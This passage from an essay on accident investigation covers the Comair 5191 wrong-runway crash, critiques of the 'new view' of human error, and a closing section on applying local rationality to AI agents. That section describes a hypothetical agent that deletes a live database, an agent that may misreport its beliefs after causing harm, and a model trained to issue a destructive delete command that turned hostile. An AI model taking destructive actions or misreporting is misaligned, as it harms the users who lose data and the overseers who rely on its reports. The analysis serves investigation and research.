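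The taxi began at 6:02. The captain steered while the first officer looked down to work through checklists, including 44 checks in 86 seconds by ALPA's count. They passed a sign reading A6 at a junction that their chart called A4. On the chart, A5 lay beyond runway 26, so ALPA suggests that the captain may have thought he had already crossed that runway. The last turn before runway 26 also resembled what used to be the last turn before runway 22.

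At the line, the captain changed the range of the weather radar and the first officer welcomed the passengers. The two then sorted out a question about the messages on a display. There was no runway sign on the first officer's side. The first officer told the controller they were ready, and the controller cleared them for takeoff without naming a runway. The controller had not noticed where the aircraft was, but a pilot could easily take the clearance to mean that the controller had seen it in the right place. The controller soon turned to administrative work.

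As the captain turned onto the runway, the first officer was reading another checklist and adjusting his seat. By the time he looked up, the aircraft was lined up for takeoff. ALPA compares what the crew expected with what was in front of them.

| What they could expect on runway 22 | What runway 26 looked like from its start |
|---|---|
| A rise about 2,000 feet along that hid the far end | A rise about 1,500 feet along that hid the far end |
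| Another runway crossing it a few hundred feet ahead | The same |
| Many edge lights out, going by the briefing | Three lights at the crossing that could pass for a broken row |
| No working centreline lights | No centreline lights |
| 150 feet wide | 150 feet of paving, with markings for 75 |

The first officer remarked on the lights at about 65 knots, just before the crossing, where the lights no longer appeared to form a row. About eight seconds later the aircraft passed 100 knots, above which Comair advised pilots to abandon a takeoff only for an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that seemed unsafe or unable to fly. The captain said "Whoa" with less than 80 feet of runway left.

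### What each version explains

The list of missed cues is useful for deciding what to change. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA, the NTSB asked for a rule that crews confirm their runway before crossing the line, for moving maps or runway alarms in cockpits, and for runway numbers painted on the taxiway surface. The list also shows that the crew could have found the right runway, but it does not explain why two experienced pilots, whom colleagues rated highly, missed so much. Byrne (2007), in *Flight Crew Performance*, the human-factors presentation to the NTSB, called their performance "uncharacteristic", which does not explain it either.

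The view from the cockpit explains much of why the crew missed the cues on the list. Many were in places where the first officer was not looking, and the captain had little reason to check something he thought he knew. ALPA says Comair pilots were used to seeing the heading marker off to one side for some departures, and nobody had taught them to use it to check the runway. But the FAA says they should have checked it as part of the checklist before takeoff.

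However, the view from the cockpit does not explain why this crew went wrong when others did not. Two other regional jets had left within minutes of flight 5191, in the same darkness and past the same signs. The FAA says their pilots had "no difficulty" finding runway 22, which is slightly too strong, since the first officer of one told investigators he had been confused for a split second, until he saw the runway 22 sign. A captain with over 18,000 hours said that after the repaving you had to stop and think about what you were doing.

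Two successful departures are weak evidence that the layout was safe. If it had led one crew in ten onto the wrong runway, two crews in a row would still have used the correct one 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The Board also found no reports of navigation trouble in the week since the airport reopened. That is stronger evidence, but pilots who are briefly confused and then correct themselves may not report it. An FAA review found at least 80 wrong-runway events between 1981 and 2006, and the common factors included short taxi routes and runways that began close together. The layout therefore probably made the mistake more likely, for this crew and for others, but something else has to explain why it happened that morning.

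The Board explained the crew's error mainly by their conversation during the taxi. It gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues and to check that they were on the right runway. It listed the conversation and the FAA's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing as contributing factors. The chairman said in an NTSB press release (2007), "This accident was caused by poor human performance."

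Pilots who chat while reading signs in the dark could plausibly lose track of their position. But the chat ended before the aircraft stopped at the line, so it cannot have distracted the pilots during the 50 seconds when, according to the Board, they had ample time to look outside. Nobody seems to have checked whether other crews also chatted on short taxis and still found their runway. If they did, the chat is a weaker explanation than it appears.

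According to the FAA's *Findings* (2022), which reproduces the Board's 28 findings, the Board accepted that the crew's chart was wrong and that they never received the notice about the closed taxiway. It decided that the missing notice was not a factor, because the pilots did not need it to find their way. ALPA argued that the notice would have made them look for runway 26, since the closed section began on the far side of that runway. The Board and ALPA could both be right, because the Board was asking whether the signs were sufficient for a pilot who read them, while ALPA was asking what would have made these pilots read them.

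The Board was divided. According to the Sun Journal, Hersman and one other member voted to name the controller's conduct as a contributing cause, and lost. In a concurring opinion quoted in Claims Journal (2007), Hersman wrote that the system "had multiple holes", but that none was significant enough to displace the pilots' actions as the probable cause. Nearly twenty years later, the Board's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), described its outlook differently, saying it had "long recognized" that human error is a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. The recommendations after Lexington fit this description much better than the statement of probable cause does.

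The Board did offer one psychological explanation, confirmation bias, which is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and neglect evidence against it. The Board wrote in its letter that the bias was at work because the crew did not evaluate the evidence that contradicted their position, but that neglect is what the bias is supposed to explain. Dekker warns about this leap from record to concept. ALPA makes the same leap when it points out in its submission that "loss of situational awareness" only replaces the words "human error", and then refers repeatedly to the crew's "situational awareness disconnect".

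### When the inside view is an invention

Dekker admits that any reconstruction "remains a fictional story", open to revision as new evidence comes in. ALPA's submission shows how easily the story can go beyond the evidence. Low barricades with flashing lights closed off the old taxiway on the far side of runway 26. In one segment, ALPA suggests that the pilots saw the barricades and took them for the closed end of a different taxiway, which would have confirmed their belief that they were at runway 22. In the next, it suggests that the pilots never saw them because the lights faced the wrong way. Either could be true, but if the crew's belief makes sense whether or not they saw the barricades, the barricades are not evidence for ALPA's account.

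The red sign for runway 26 is a worse case. It stood ahead and to the left of the captain while he waited at the line. Because he did not act on it, ALPA infers that he never saw it. He may well have missed it, but ALPA is assuming that his actions made sense, which is what the account was meant to show.

Knowing the outcome can mislead sympathetic investigators as well as harsh ones. ALPA knew that the crew had mistaken one runway for the other, and found eight ways in which the two looked alike. Two of these, that the far end was out of sight and that it looked like a dark hole, are nearly the same. Another was the width, although the painted markings differed by half. ALPA was also picking fragments to fit a theory, though one more favorable to the pilots.

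Dekker's main safeguard is to leave a trail, so that others can follow each step from the record to the conclusion and dispute it. He also quotes Woods's advice to resolve every anomaly. An account deserves more confidence if it covers all the known facts, including the awkward ones. The trail makes ALPA's two stories about the barricades easy to find. Covering all the facts is a weaker test, because an inventive enough investigator can always do it.

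Investigators can better reconstruct what a crew believed by looking for evidence that does not depend on the action being explained. The captain changed the radar range as he stopped at the line, and the first officer welcomed the passengers and said they were ready. Pilots worried about their position would be unlikely to have kept preparing to leave. The heading marker was still set for runway 22, which shows which runway they intended to use. The claim that they believed they were at runway 22 is therefore well supported, and the Board and ALPA agree on it. There is much less evidence that the A6 sign misled the captain, because nothing he said or did shows how he interpreted it. A good report would distinguish claims supported by this kind of evidence from claims that lack it.

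Some guesses can be tested directly. ALPA believed that the first officer could have seen the sign for runway 26 for only a few moments, from across the cockpit. Photographs taken from his seat along the taxiway would have supported or refuted this, and ALPA regretted that the investigation had not produced any. The explanation of his remark about the lights has better support. Photographs show what looks like a broken row of lights from the start of runway 26 and no lights near the crossing, where he spoke.

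An investigator can also test the account against crews who got it right. The other first officer looked up from his duties, felt confused and then saw the sign for runway 22. If ALPA's description of the darkness, the chart and the workload fits his flight equally well, it doesn't explain why only the crew of flight 5191 made the error. The difference might have been what that flight's first officer had said about the lights, or the conversation, or chance.

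A stricter check would run the substitution test in a simulator. Investigators would give the old chart and the same briefing to pilots who have never heard of the accident, then ask them at the line which runway is in front of them.

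## The new view of human error and its critics

The Board blamed the crash of flight 5191 mainly on the crew's failure to check their runway, while ALPA wanted to know what had led to that failure. This is roughly the difference between the old view of human error, under which investigators can stop once they find an error, and the new view, under which they start from the error and look for its causes.

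### The case for going further

Dekker thinks the old view rests on the beliefs that systems are basically safe, that unreliable people are the main threat to them, and that systems should be protected from those people through selection, procedures, automation, training and discipline. Woods and Cook find the same pattern in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, where people claim after failures that erratic individuals "undermine systems which otherwise worked as designed".

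According to Dekker, pointing out where people went wrong "does not explain much" and may not prevent the next accident. Dekker, Siegenthaler and Laursen (2007) give the reason: what made sense to the person involved "may make sense to other practitioners too". If one in five operators would have made Ana's mistake, dismissing her leaves a one-in-five chance that her replacement will make it the next time the pump trips all night. Giving the tank alarm a different tone would help both Ana and her replacement.

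Dekker goes further in *Accidents Are Normal and Human Error Does Not Exist*, presenting human error as an effect of trouble inside the system rather than a cause. But an error can be both, as Ana's mistake was: it resulted partly from the shared tone and led to the overflow. The new view is easier to defend if it is limited to the claim that an error is a poor place for an investigation to stop.

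### One name for several programmes

The idea predates its name. Dekker finds it implicit in Fitts and Jones's work on cockpits, and *State of science* (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021) describes two papers from 1983, the year NATO held a conference on human error. In one, Woods called for researchers to look "behind human error" at the design of the system. In the other, Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, questioned whether human error existed as a phenomenon.

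In *The 'new view' of human error*, Le Coze (2022) traces the new view to cognitive systems engineering, a school started by Woods, Hollnagel and Jens Rasmussen that studies people and their machines as a single system. Dekker turned the school's ideas into the "new view" in the early 2000s. Soon afterwards he began to argue against the legacy of James Reason, and Le Coze considers this argument more radical than anything Dekker's predecessors had said. Yet in 2007 Dekker and colleagues still cited Reason as one of the sources of the new view.

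The label has since spread to programmes concerned more with running an organisation than with investigating accidents. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020), a hostile review, groups the first four programmes in the table below as "New-View". Le Coze includes the fifth among the programmes that grew out of cognitive systems engineering.

| Programme | Main proponents | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
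| Resilience engineering | Hollnagel, Woods and others | Build systems that keep working through disturbances |
| Safety-II | Hollnagel | Make as many things as possible go right, instead of as few as possible go wrong |
| Safety differently | Dekker | Look for the presence of useful capacities, not just the absence of accidents |
| Human and organizational performance | Conklin | Treat an error as a reason to look for weaknesses in the system and build defences |
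| Graceful extensibility | Woods | Study how a system stretches when a surprise challenges its limits |

Proponents of the new view disagree about which programmes belong to it. Cooper reports that Hollnagel does not count Safety-II as new view, nor safety differently, because one of its aims is to reduce injuries. Supporters of both programmes still promote them as new view. Pedersen reports in *Standardisation or resilience* that writers on healthcare sometimes present the new approach as a substitute for the old one and sometimes as a supplement to it.

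An objection to one programme may therefore not apply to another. An investigator can examine what led to an operator's error, as Dekker recommends, without accepting Hollnagel's advice to study what goes right.

### Whether anyone holds the old view

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, says that in 40 years of safety work she has not seen "Safety-I", Hollnagel's name for the conventional practice he wants to replace. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls it a straw man. Safety-I supposedly regards people mainly as a hazard. Leveson replies that engineers keep people in systems because people can deal with events that nobody foresaw, and that engineers who wanted strict compliance with a procedure would automate the job. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, adds that Safety-I has never been the prevailing approach in any industry. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, notes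 that the debate effectively has only one party, since hardly anyone outside the Safety-II community uses the term "Safety-I".

Dekker's old view is open to a similar complaint to the one made about Safety-I, though the two are not quite the same. *"Old" and "new" safety thinking* (Karanikas, Chionis and Plioutsias, 2020) surveyed aviation investigators and found that they accepted and applied parts of both views. *Tracing New Safety Thinking Practices in Safety Investigation Reports* (Karanikas and Chionis, 2019) looked for nine "new" practices in 277 reports that five aviation authorities published between 1999 and 2016. All nine appeared, and only one changed significantly in frequency over the period. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that investigators were already working partly in the new way and that years of advocacy had made little difference to how they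 worked.

People still blame the operator and look no further. Leveson herself grants that operators have been "a convenient scapegoat" for mistakes in engineering and management. Read and colleagues report that safety writers commonly attribute between 50% and 90% of accidents to human failure, depending on the industry. The US road safety agency assigned 94% of crashes to the driver, which others took to mean that human error caused 94% of serious accidents. These figures suggest that people follow the old view more out of habit than because they hold it as a theory. They do not show that anyone holds every belief on Dekker's list, because someone who assigns a crash to the driver may still ask whether the road contributed.

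Leveson's explanation of accidents is closer to the new view than her tone suggests. She attributes many accidents to a mismatch between the real state of a process and a person's or computer's model of it. For example, a spacecraft's software might register a landing too early and shut off the engines. She also criticizes the report on the Cali crash for naming the crew's confusion about the automation as a cause, when it should have named the automation's design.

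She objects mainly to learning from success. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, and so "go right", while releasing more pollution. A long run without accidents also makes people overconfident, and a procedure that has always worked may fail in new conditions. These are good arguments against relying on Safety-II, but not against looking for the causes of an operator's error.

### Negligence and the three questions

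The National Health Service in England has adopted a version of the new approach. Couto and Welch (2026), in *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On*, explain that the NHS incident framework aims to move from blaming individuals to examining the system. The framework became compulsory in autumn 2023 for all NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. Investigators previously relied on root cause analysis, which traces a chain of causes back from the incident.

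Challinor, Berzins and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, interviewed 19 people who worked on patient safety in two mental health trusts. None preferred root cause analysis, but some worried the new investigations could overlook poor practice by individuals. One spoke of "missing the bad apple". Another, who had worked under a similar policy, felt it had gone too far one way and that "there may be occasions where actually people have done wrong".

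If every action made sense to the person who took it, then it can seem that nobody is ever at fault. This does not follow, because the dispute runs together three questions:

- Why did the person do it?
- Was it a good decision, given the information available at the time?
- What should happen to the person now?

In a hypothetical case, a nurse named Ben is alone on a ward at night with a patient in severe pain. The patient needs morphine, and the rules require a second nurse to check the dose, but the nearest one is ten minutes away. The hospital has recently switched to stronger ampoules. Ben checks the dose himself, misreads the label and injects the morphine, and the patient dies.

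It is easy to understand why he skipped the check. The hospital had cut the ward's second night nurse six months earlier. Since then, all the night staff had skipped the check when they were busy, and nothing had gone wrong.

Skipping the check was still a poor decision. Ben knew that nurses sometimes misread labels and that the check exists to catch this. Suppose he would have put the chance of a fatal mistake at one in 2,000, and a second nurse would have caught it. If 2,000 nurses in his position skip the check, they spare 2,000 patients ten minutes of pain, and one patient dies. Most people would tell those nurses to wait for the check. They should say the same about Ben even if his patient had lived. Otherwise, they are showing outcome bias.

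What should happen to Ben depends on other facts. He reported the overdose at once, and his supervisor had known about the skipped checks for months. Ending his career would punish one nurse for something the whole ward did with the supervisor's knowledge, so the hospital might reasonably retrain him and keep him on. If he had forged a colleague's initials on the drug chart after the death, he should probably lose his job, even though his reasons for giving the injection and the quality of that decision would be the same.

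The law of negligence already separates the first question from the other two. The test is what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, so a nurse can be negligent even though his action made sense to him. The new view is therefore compatible with accountability, unless its supporters treat explaining an action as excusing it.

Judging a decision also requires choosing which information counts. Suppose Ben had read a notice about the stronger ampoules but forgotten it. His decision looks worse when judged by everything he had learned than by what he had in mind at the bedside. Anyone explaining the decision has to use what he had in mind, but someone evaluating it can use either standard and should say which.

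Supporters of the new view often have an answer to the third question too. *Accident Report Interpretation* (Heraghty, Dekker and Rae, 2018) argues that workers who fear punishment stop reporting their mistakes, and it favors "restorative" measures, which address the harm and its causes. The claim about punishment may be right, but it needs its own evidence, because finding out why Ben skipped the check does not show what effects punishment has.

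### Managers had reasons too

Some of Challinor and colleagues' interviewees thought accountability was moving from frontline staff to middle managers. Dekker recognises the problem in *Systems Thinking 1.0 and Systems Thinking 2.0*, conceding that systems thinking often comes down to "finding broken parts further away in space and time from the accident".

In Ben's case, the broken part would be the manager who cut the second night nurse. When she made the cut, she had to save one salary, nights had the fewest recorded incidents, and nobody had told her how the ward would do its drug checks. The decision looks reckless now that a patient has died, but she may have made a hundred like it that year that nobody remembers. An investigator who finds Ben's action understandable and the manager's careless may simply be judging her with the hindsight bias they avoided with Ben.

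To be consistent, we should ask the same three questions about the manager. Her reasons explain the cut, but they don't make it a good decision. She had weeks to think, while Ben had minutes, so it is fair to expect more checking from her. If she never asked how one nurse would manage a two-nurse check, the cut was a poor decision even when judged by what she could easily have found out at the time. Whether she should face consequences is a separate question, as it was for Ben.

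This could go on indefinitely, because the manager's budget came from a board that had its own reasons. An investigation meant to prevent the next death can stop where somebody can change something that matters, whether or not anyone there was at fault. The staffing decision is one such place, since it affects every night shift on the ward. Dekker would rather replace the search for broken parts with complexity science, which studies how small inputs can have large effects. It is less clear what recommendations an investigation of that kind would produce for the hospital.

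### What researchers have measured

Cooper complains that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that any of the new-view programmes reduces accidents or injuries, yet regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand have taken up the ideas. Proponents describe these ideas as a perspective, a movement or a mental model, which gives researchers little to test.

Even a real fall in injuries would be hard to detect. Suppose a company has ten serious injuries in a typical year, and a better way of investigating would prevent two of them. If injuries occur independently, a company that changed nothing would still have eight or fewer in about a third of years. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 35 such companies using the new method for a year and 35 using the old one, and more if the companies differed in other ways. This difficulty explains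 why evidence of a fall is missing, but a fall still has not been shown.

The older methods have no better record. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health workers' views in Australia and elsewhere, concludes from earlier research that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm. So although Cooper's objection is a good reason not to promise fewer injuries, it does little to justify returning to the older methods.

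Few studies have examined what new-view investigations change, and most of them count recommendations. Cooper's broader statement that no published evidence bears on any part of the new view was too strong, because Heraghty and colleagues had tested one part two years earlier. They gave each of 93 construction staff one of three reports on the same accident and asked for three corrective actions. Readers of a conventional report, which focused on workers' errors, aimed 28% of their proposals at the people involved, compared with 8% for readers of a report organised around the system and 5% for readers of one that gave each person's account in full. Only readers of the conventional report suggested punishment, four times in all.

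However, the conventional report was a real one, while Heraghty wrote the other two for the experiment and included background facts that the real one left out. Those facts may have changed readers' minds regardless of style. The researchers reply that a report's style determines which facts go into it. This is often true, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of better information from the effect of a new-view format.

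In *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) compared seven investigation reports that a mental health trust produced under the new NHS framework with seven from the earlier regime. Two of the researchers scored each report from 0 (little evidence) to 2 (good evidence) on eight questions. Both sets of reports got full marks for clarity, and the table gives the average scores on the rest.

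| Question | Earlier reports | New reports | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it involve the people affected? | 0.86 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Did it take a systems approach? | 1.14 | 2.00 | Yes |
| Did it treat human error as a symptom? | 0.86 | 1.43 | No |
| Did it avoid the language of blame? | 0.86 | 1.57 | No |
| Did it consider local rationality? | 1.42 | 1.86 | No |
| Did it avoid dwelling on what people could have done? | 1.00 | 1.57 | No |
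| Were its recommendations systems-focused, evidence-based and collaborative? | 1.00 | 1.86 | Yes |

All seven scores rose, but the rise on the four questions closest to the new view could be due to chance. With so few reports, a real improvement could also easily fall short of statistical significance. The earlier reports already scored fairly well on local rationality, which fits what Karanikas and Chionis found in aviation. The trust had completed 28 investigations in the earlier year and only seven in the later one, so investigators may simply have had more time for each.

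The recommendations did not become noticeably stronger. In both groups, most were administrative measures, which Challinor and colleagues rank as the least effective kind. Nearly half of the 136 recommendations in the new reports were to update a procedure, remind staff of a rule or standard, or check that they had complied, compared with a quarter of the 57 in the earlier reports. One new report recommended that professionals "demonstrate in-depth professional curiosity". Six of the earlier recommendations concerned staffing, budgets or the physical environment, such as lockers for mobile phones, but none of the new ones did. The two groups of reports covered different incidents, so these counts cannot show that the new approach leads to weaker recommendations. But investigators who adopt it can evidently still recommend telling staff to follow the rules.

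## What a point of view could be in an AI system

When an accident involves an AI agent, an investigator who asks why its action made sense "to it" may be asking about a point of view that doesn't exist. Suppose a company uses a language-model agent to free up space on its servers. The instructions include the false line "Everything on this server is a copy made for testing", which somebody pasted in from an old job. The agent deletes a database, and the company loses a day's orders. The transcript includes the false line, but it also shows that the agent had opened a log in which new orders were arriving every few seconds. The investigator would like to write that the agent deleted the database because it thought the data was a copy. Whether that could be literally true or is only a manner of speaking depends on what "point of view" means.

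### Four senses of the phrase

A point of view can be the information available to a system. For the agent, this is its context and whatever it learned in training. An investigator can read the context word for word, which nobody could do for Ana, the tank operator. But a reviewer who says the agent "had the log in front of it" is assuming that anyone who had the data noticed and understood it, an assumption Woods and Cook warn about.

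A point of view can also mean the system's working beliefs, the belief-like states that drive its behaviour. The agent had a working belief that the server was a copy if something in it represented the server that way and made deletion more likely.

A rationale is a set of goals and beliefs that would make an action reasonable. Observers construct rationales, and they can usually construct several for the same action. For example, the agent may have believed the data was a copy, or it may have believed the data was live and prioritized finishing the job.

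Finally, a point of view can be conscious experience: what it is like, if it is like anything, to be the system.

| Sense | Ana, when the alarm sounded | The agent, when it deleted the database |
|---|---|---|
| Available information | The tone, the line on her second screen, her training | The instructions, the log, what it learned in training |
| Working beliefs | The pump has tripped again | Perhaps: this server holds only copies |
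| Rationale | The tank has an hour to go, so deal with the pump | Nobody needs this data, so delete it to free space |
| Experience | How the tone sounded to her | Unknown, and possibly nothing |

A local-rationality reconstruction needs a rationale and evidence that the system's working beliefs and goals matched it. The information available to the system helps because it limits what the system could have believed, and it is easier to check than the rationale, beliefs or goals.

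Investigators can reconstruct a point of view without knowing what the experience was like. Ana left the valve open because she took the tone for the pump's, and that explanation would be the same whether the tone sounded shrill or faint to her. Some pilots in the 1947 study felt a motion that their instruments contradicted, and that feeling mattered to the investigation because of what it led them to believe and do. Investigators also explain decisions that people made by routine, without noticing, and so had no experience of making.

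An investigator can describe what an AI system believed without settling whether belief requires consciousness. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids this dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs". Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, whatever is or isn't going on inside. An investigator needs only this sense of "belief" to explain why the system deleted the database. Consciousness might still matter to the separate question of what should happen to the system afterwards, for instance whether anyone could wrong it by shutting it down.

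### The case for extending the principle

Local rationality came partly from work on machines. Newell presented *The Knowledge Level* to an audience of AI researchers in 1980, and he said it only made explicit how they already talked about their programs. One of his examples is the remark that a chess program can't avoid a tie "because it doesn't know about repetition of positions". Researchers who said this meant that no amount of further processing would lead the program, as it stood, to the right move. Woods and Cook, who built on Newell's principle, likewise wrote that "human (and real machine) problem-solvers" have finite capabilities. This history shows that the extension is natural, but the argument for it has to stand by itself:

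1. If attributing beliefs and goals to a system predicts its behaviour well, including in situations nobody has yet observed, then the beliefs and goals help to explain that behaviour.
2. Some AI systems are predictable in this way.
3. These systems have limited and sometimes false information, and cannot consider everything that bears on a task.
4. A system like this can therefore do something harmful that is reasonable given its beliefs and goals.
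5. Investigators can find evidence of those beliefs and goals besides the harmful action itself.
6. So investigators can sometimes establish why an action made sense to an AI system, and can sometimes discover that their account is wrong.

Hardly anyone would dispute the third premise, and the fourth follows from the others. The first is philosophical, and its best-known defender is Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that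 it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if this last method reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, that thing really is a believer.

For Dennett, attributing beliefs and desires to something has to yield predictions that we didn't have before. This excludes a lectern, for example. One could say that it doesn't move because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

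Dennett thinks beliefs capture something real that even an observer who fully understands the mechanism would miss by ignoring them. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body without mentioning beliefs. They would miss that the broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the effect on the market would be the same. Similarly, the agent could have deleted the database with any of several commands. Saying that it took the data for a copy explains the deletion whichever command it used, and also lets us predict that it would have deleted a second database on the same server.

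Dennett also says that an observer should, by default, assume that a system believes the relevant truths it has been in a position to learn. A false belief needs a specific explanation. For example, a source that seemed reliable may have told the system something untrue. An investigator who says the agent believed the data was a copy therefore has to show where the mistake came from, and here the pasted line is an obvious candidate.

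Newell thought that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems, but he claimed that such descriptions refer to real features of a system and took Dennett to hold that they depend on the observer. In *True Believers*, Dennett says that an observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Either position is enough for an investigator, because under both a wrong attribution will sooner or later lead to a wrong prediction.

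Other philosophers reject the approach or want more than prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine the models' internals and argue that they satisfy key conditions of several theories of what it is to represent the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, argue that disputes over the models' abilities come from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more experiments alone are unlikely to end them. The first premise is modest. Even if the agent's written reasoning has no literal meaning, we could still predict which files it will delete by attributing a belief to it.

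### Evidence that models act on something like beliefs

The second premise is an empirical claim, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested on nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The tests covered three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social-science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In each area, they gave the model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases. For a Werewolf game, one prompt asked for the probability that a certain player was the werewolf, and two asked for rougher ratings. The other thirteen asked for decisions, such as whether to vote that player out.

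Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers in each case to estimate a single number for how strongly the model believed that the player was the werewolf. They then used this number to predict the remaining answers. A single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for reading it were complicated enough, so they allowed only simple rules, under which a higher number had to mean that the model was more likely to vote the player out.

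Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets that test whether a model is consistent. Suppose a bet gains *r* points if the player is the werewolf, which has probability *p*, and loses one point if not. The expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). With *r* = 2, the model should accept the bet at any probability above one third. A second prompt stated the one-third threshold outright, and a third described missing a werewolf as twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. A model that acts on a belief and follows its instructions should respond to all three alike.

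For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also remained accurate for subjects and kinds of prompt that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their rules. Weaker models were much less predictable, and the threshold of certainty behind their choices was often higher when the same choice was presented as a bet. The strongest model hardly showed this effect.

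These results support the second premise for capable models making one-off, yes-or-no decisions. The results do not cover agents that work for hours with tools, and Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as the next thing to study. They also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. Good prediction on average does not show that a belief produced any particular action, just as people usually having reasons does not show that a given pilot had one.

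### When the model is playing a character

During training, a language model learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, real and fictional. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) therefore suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character, or more exactly as playing many possible characters at once, which the conversation narrows down. This lets people use words such as "knows" and "thinks" without crediting the model with human traits it lacks. It could also undermine an investigator's attempt to reconstruct the agent's point of view. An investigator who asks why Macbeth killed Duncan can find reasons in the play, but they are not the actor's reasons. Similarly, the agent may have deleted the database only because it was playing an engineer, in which case the beliefs the investigator reconstructs would be the engineer's.

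However, the agent really deleted the data, whereas an actor playing Macbeth doesn't kill anyone. Shanahan (2024) concedes in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* that there is little difference between role play and the real thing when an agent makes purchases or sends emails for a user. The character's beliefs can also help explain the deletion. If correcting the false line would have prevented it, then the character's belief affected what happened, whoever we say the belief belongs to.

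The objection does mean that the investigator also has to find out which character was active. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review evidence that some characters, which they call personas, are stable patterns with identifiable causes inside the model. In one experiment they describe, researchers found an internal signal that tracks which tasks a model prefers. In the ordinary assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a fraudulent email. In an "evil" persona, it was strong for the fraudulent email. Another study found that a signal for whether a statement is true also depended on the persona. So an investigator who questions a model in its ordinary assistant persona can't safely assume that the answers apply to an agent that had drifted into another one.

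### When stated beliefs differ from working beliefs

An agent may write "this is only a copy" but act on a different belief. Smolin and Wilder's results are somewhat reassuring about capable models. In the best models, the single answer giving a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, while in weak models it had much less. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models lie, also reports that larger models gave more consistent answers when asked about the same belief in different ways.

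But consistency doesn't prove that a belief drives action, since a liar can be consistent too. Smolin and Wilder's models also had no obvious reason to misreport the chance that a patient had kidney disease. An agent that has just deleted live orders might have a reason to misreport its beliefs, especially if its context now includes the complaint.

An investigator should treat the agent's statements, like Ana's, as the beginning of the evidence. The investigator can then go further in ways that no human operator would allow. In mid-run questioning, the investigator cuts the transcript off just before the deletion, inserts a question such as "What is on this server?", and lets the model answer. The answer can't reflect knowledge of the outcome, although the question might prompt the model to consider something it otherwise would not have. In resampling, the investigator runs the model again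 from a chosen point, often after editing the evidence, and sees what it does.

Researchers can sometimes also find working states inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's model, was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to write a line that rhymed with it. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal activity representing the word "rabbit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the new line, and then influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". This is evidence of something like an intention, and it doesn't rest on anything the model said about itself. Finding a state that means "this server is a copy" in a long agent run would be much harder.

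### When the cause lies in training

A model's action sometimes has little to do with the situation in its context. In another experiment that Beckmann and Butlin review, researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that forcibly deletes all the files in a folder. If that model issued the command during a clean-up job, it would be pointless to ask what it had believed about the files.

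Training doesn't always compete with local rationality, though. Ana learned what the tones meant in training, and presumably learned to answer the phone growing up, but both helped to form her point of view. Training likewise gives a model general knowledge and standing goals, such as completing the task, which it then applies to whatever is in its context. But if the agent deletes the database regardless of what is written about it in the instructions and the log, its point of view doesn't explain the action. The action then resembles a slip or a bad habit, and the investigator should examine how the developer trained the model.

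In the same experiment, the model trained on the deletion command also became hostile in unrelated conversations, and it named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Beckmann and Butlin think the training moved the model into a persona that already existed within it. In such a case, the agent's actions might be reasonable given its goals, and the question would be how it came to have those goals. The local-rationality principle doesn't answer that question for people either. For example, it can't explain why Harold Shipman wanted his patients dead.

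### Whose point of view it is

A human operator has one body and one memory, but a developer can run thousands of instances of a model at once. A conversation can move between computers, or even between models. Philosophers have proposed several units that might have the beliefs:

| Unit | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The trained program that all the instances share | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
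| The hardware | A particular machine running the model | One machine may serve many conversations, and one conversation may use many machines |
| The instance | The model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware | It can change character partway through |
| The thread | The conversation itself, even if another model takes it over | The new model may not share the old one's internal states |
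| The persona | A stable character, within one instance or across many | It is hard to say where one persona ends and another begins |

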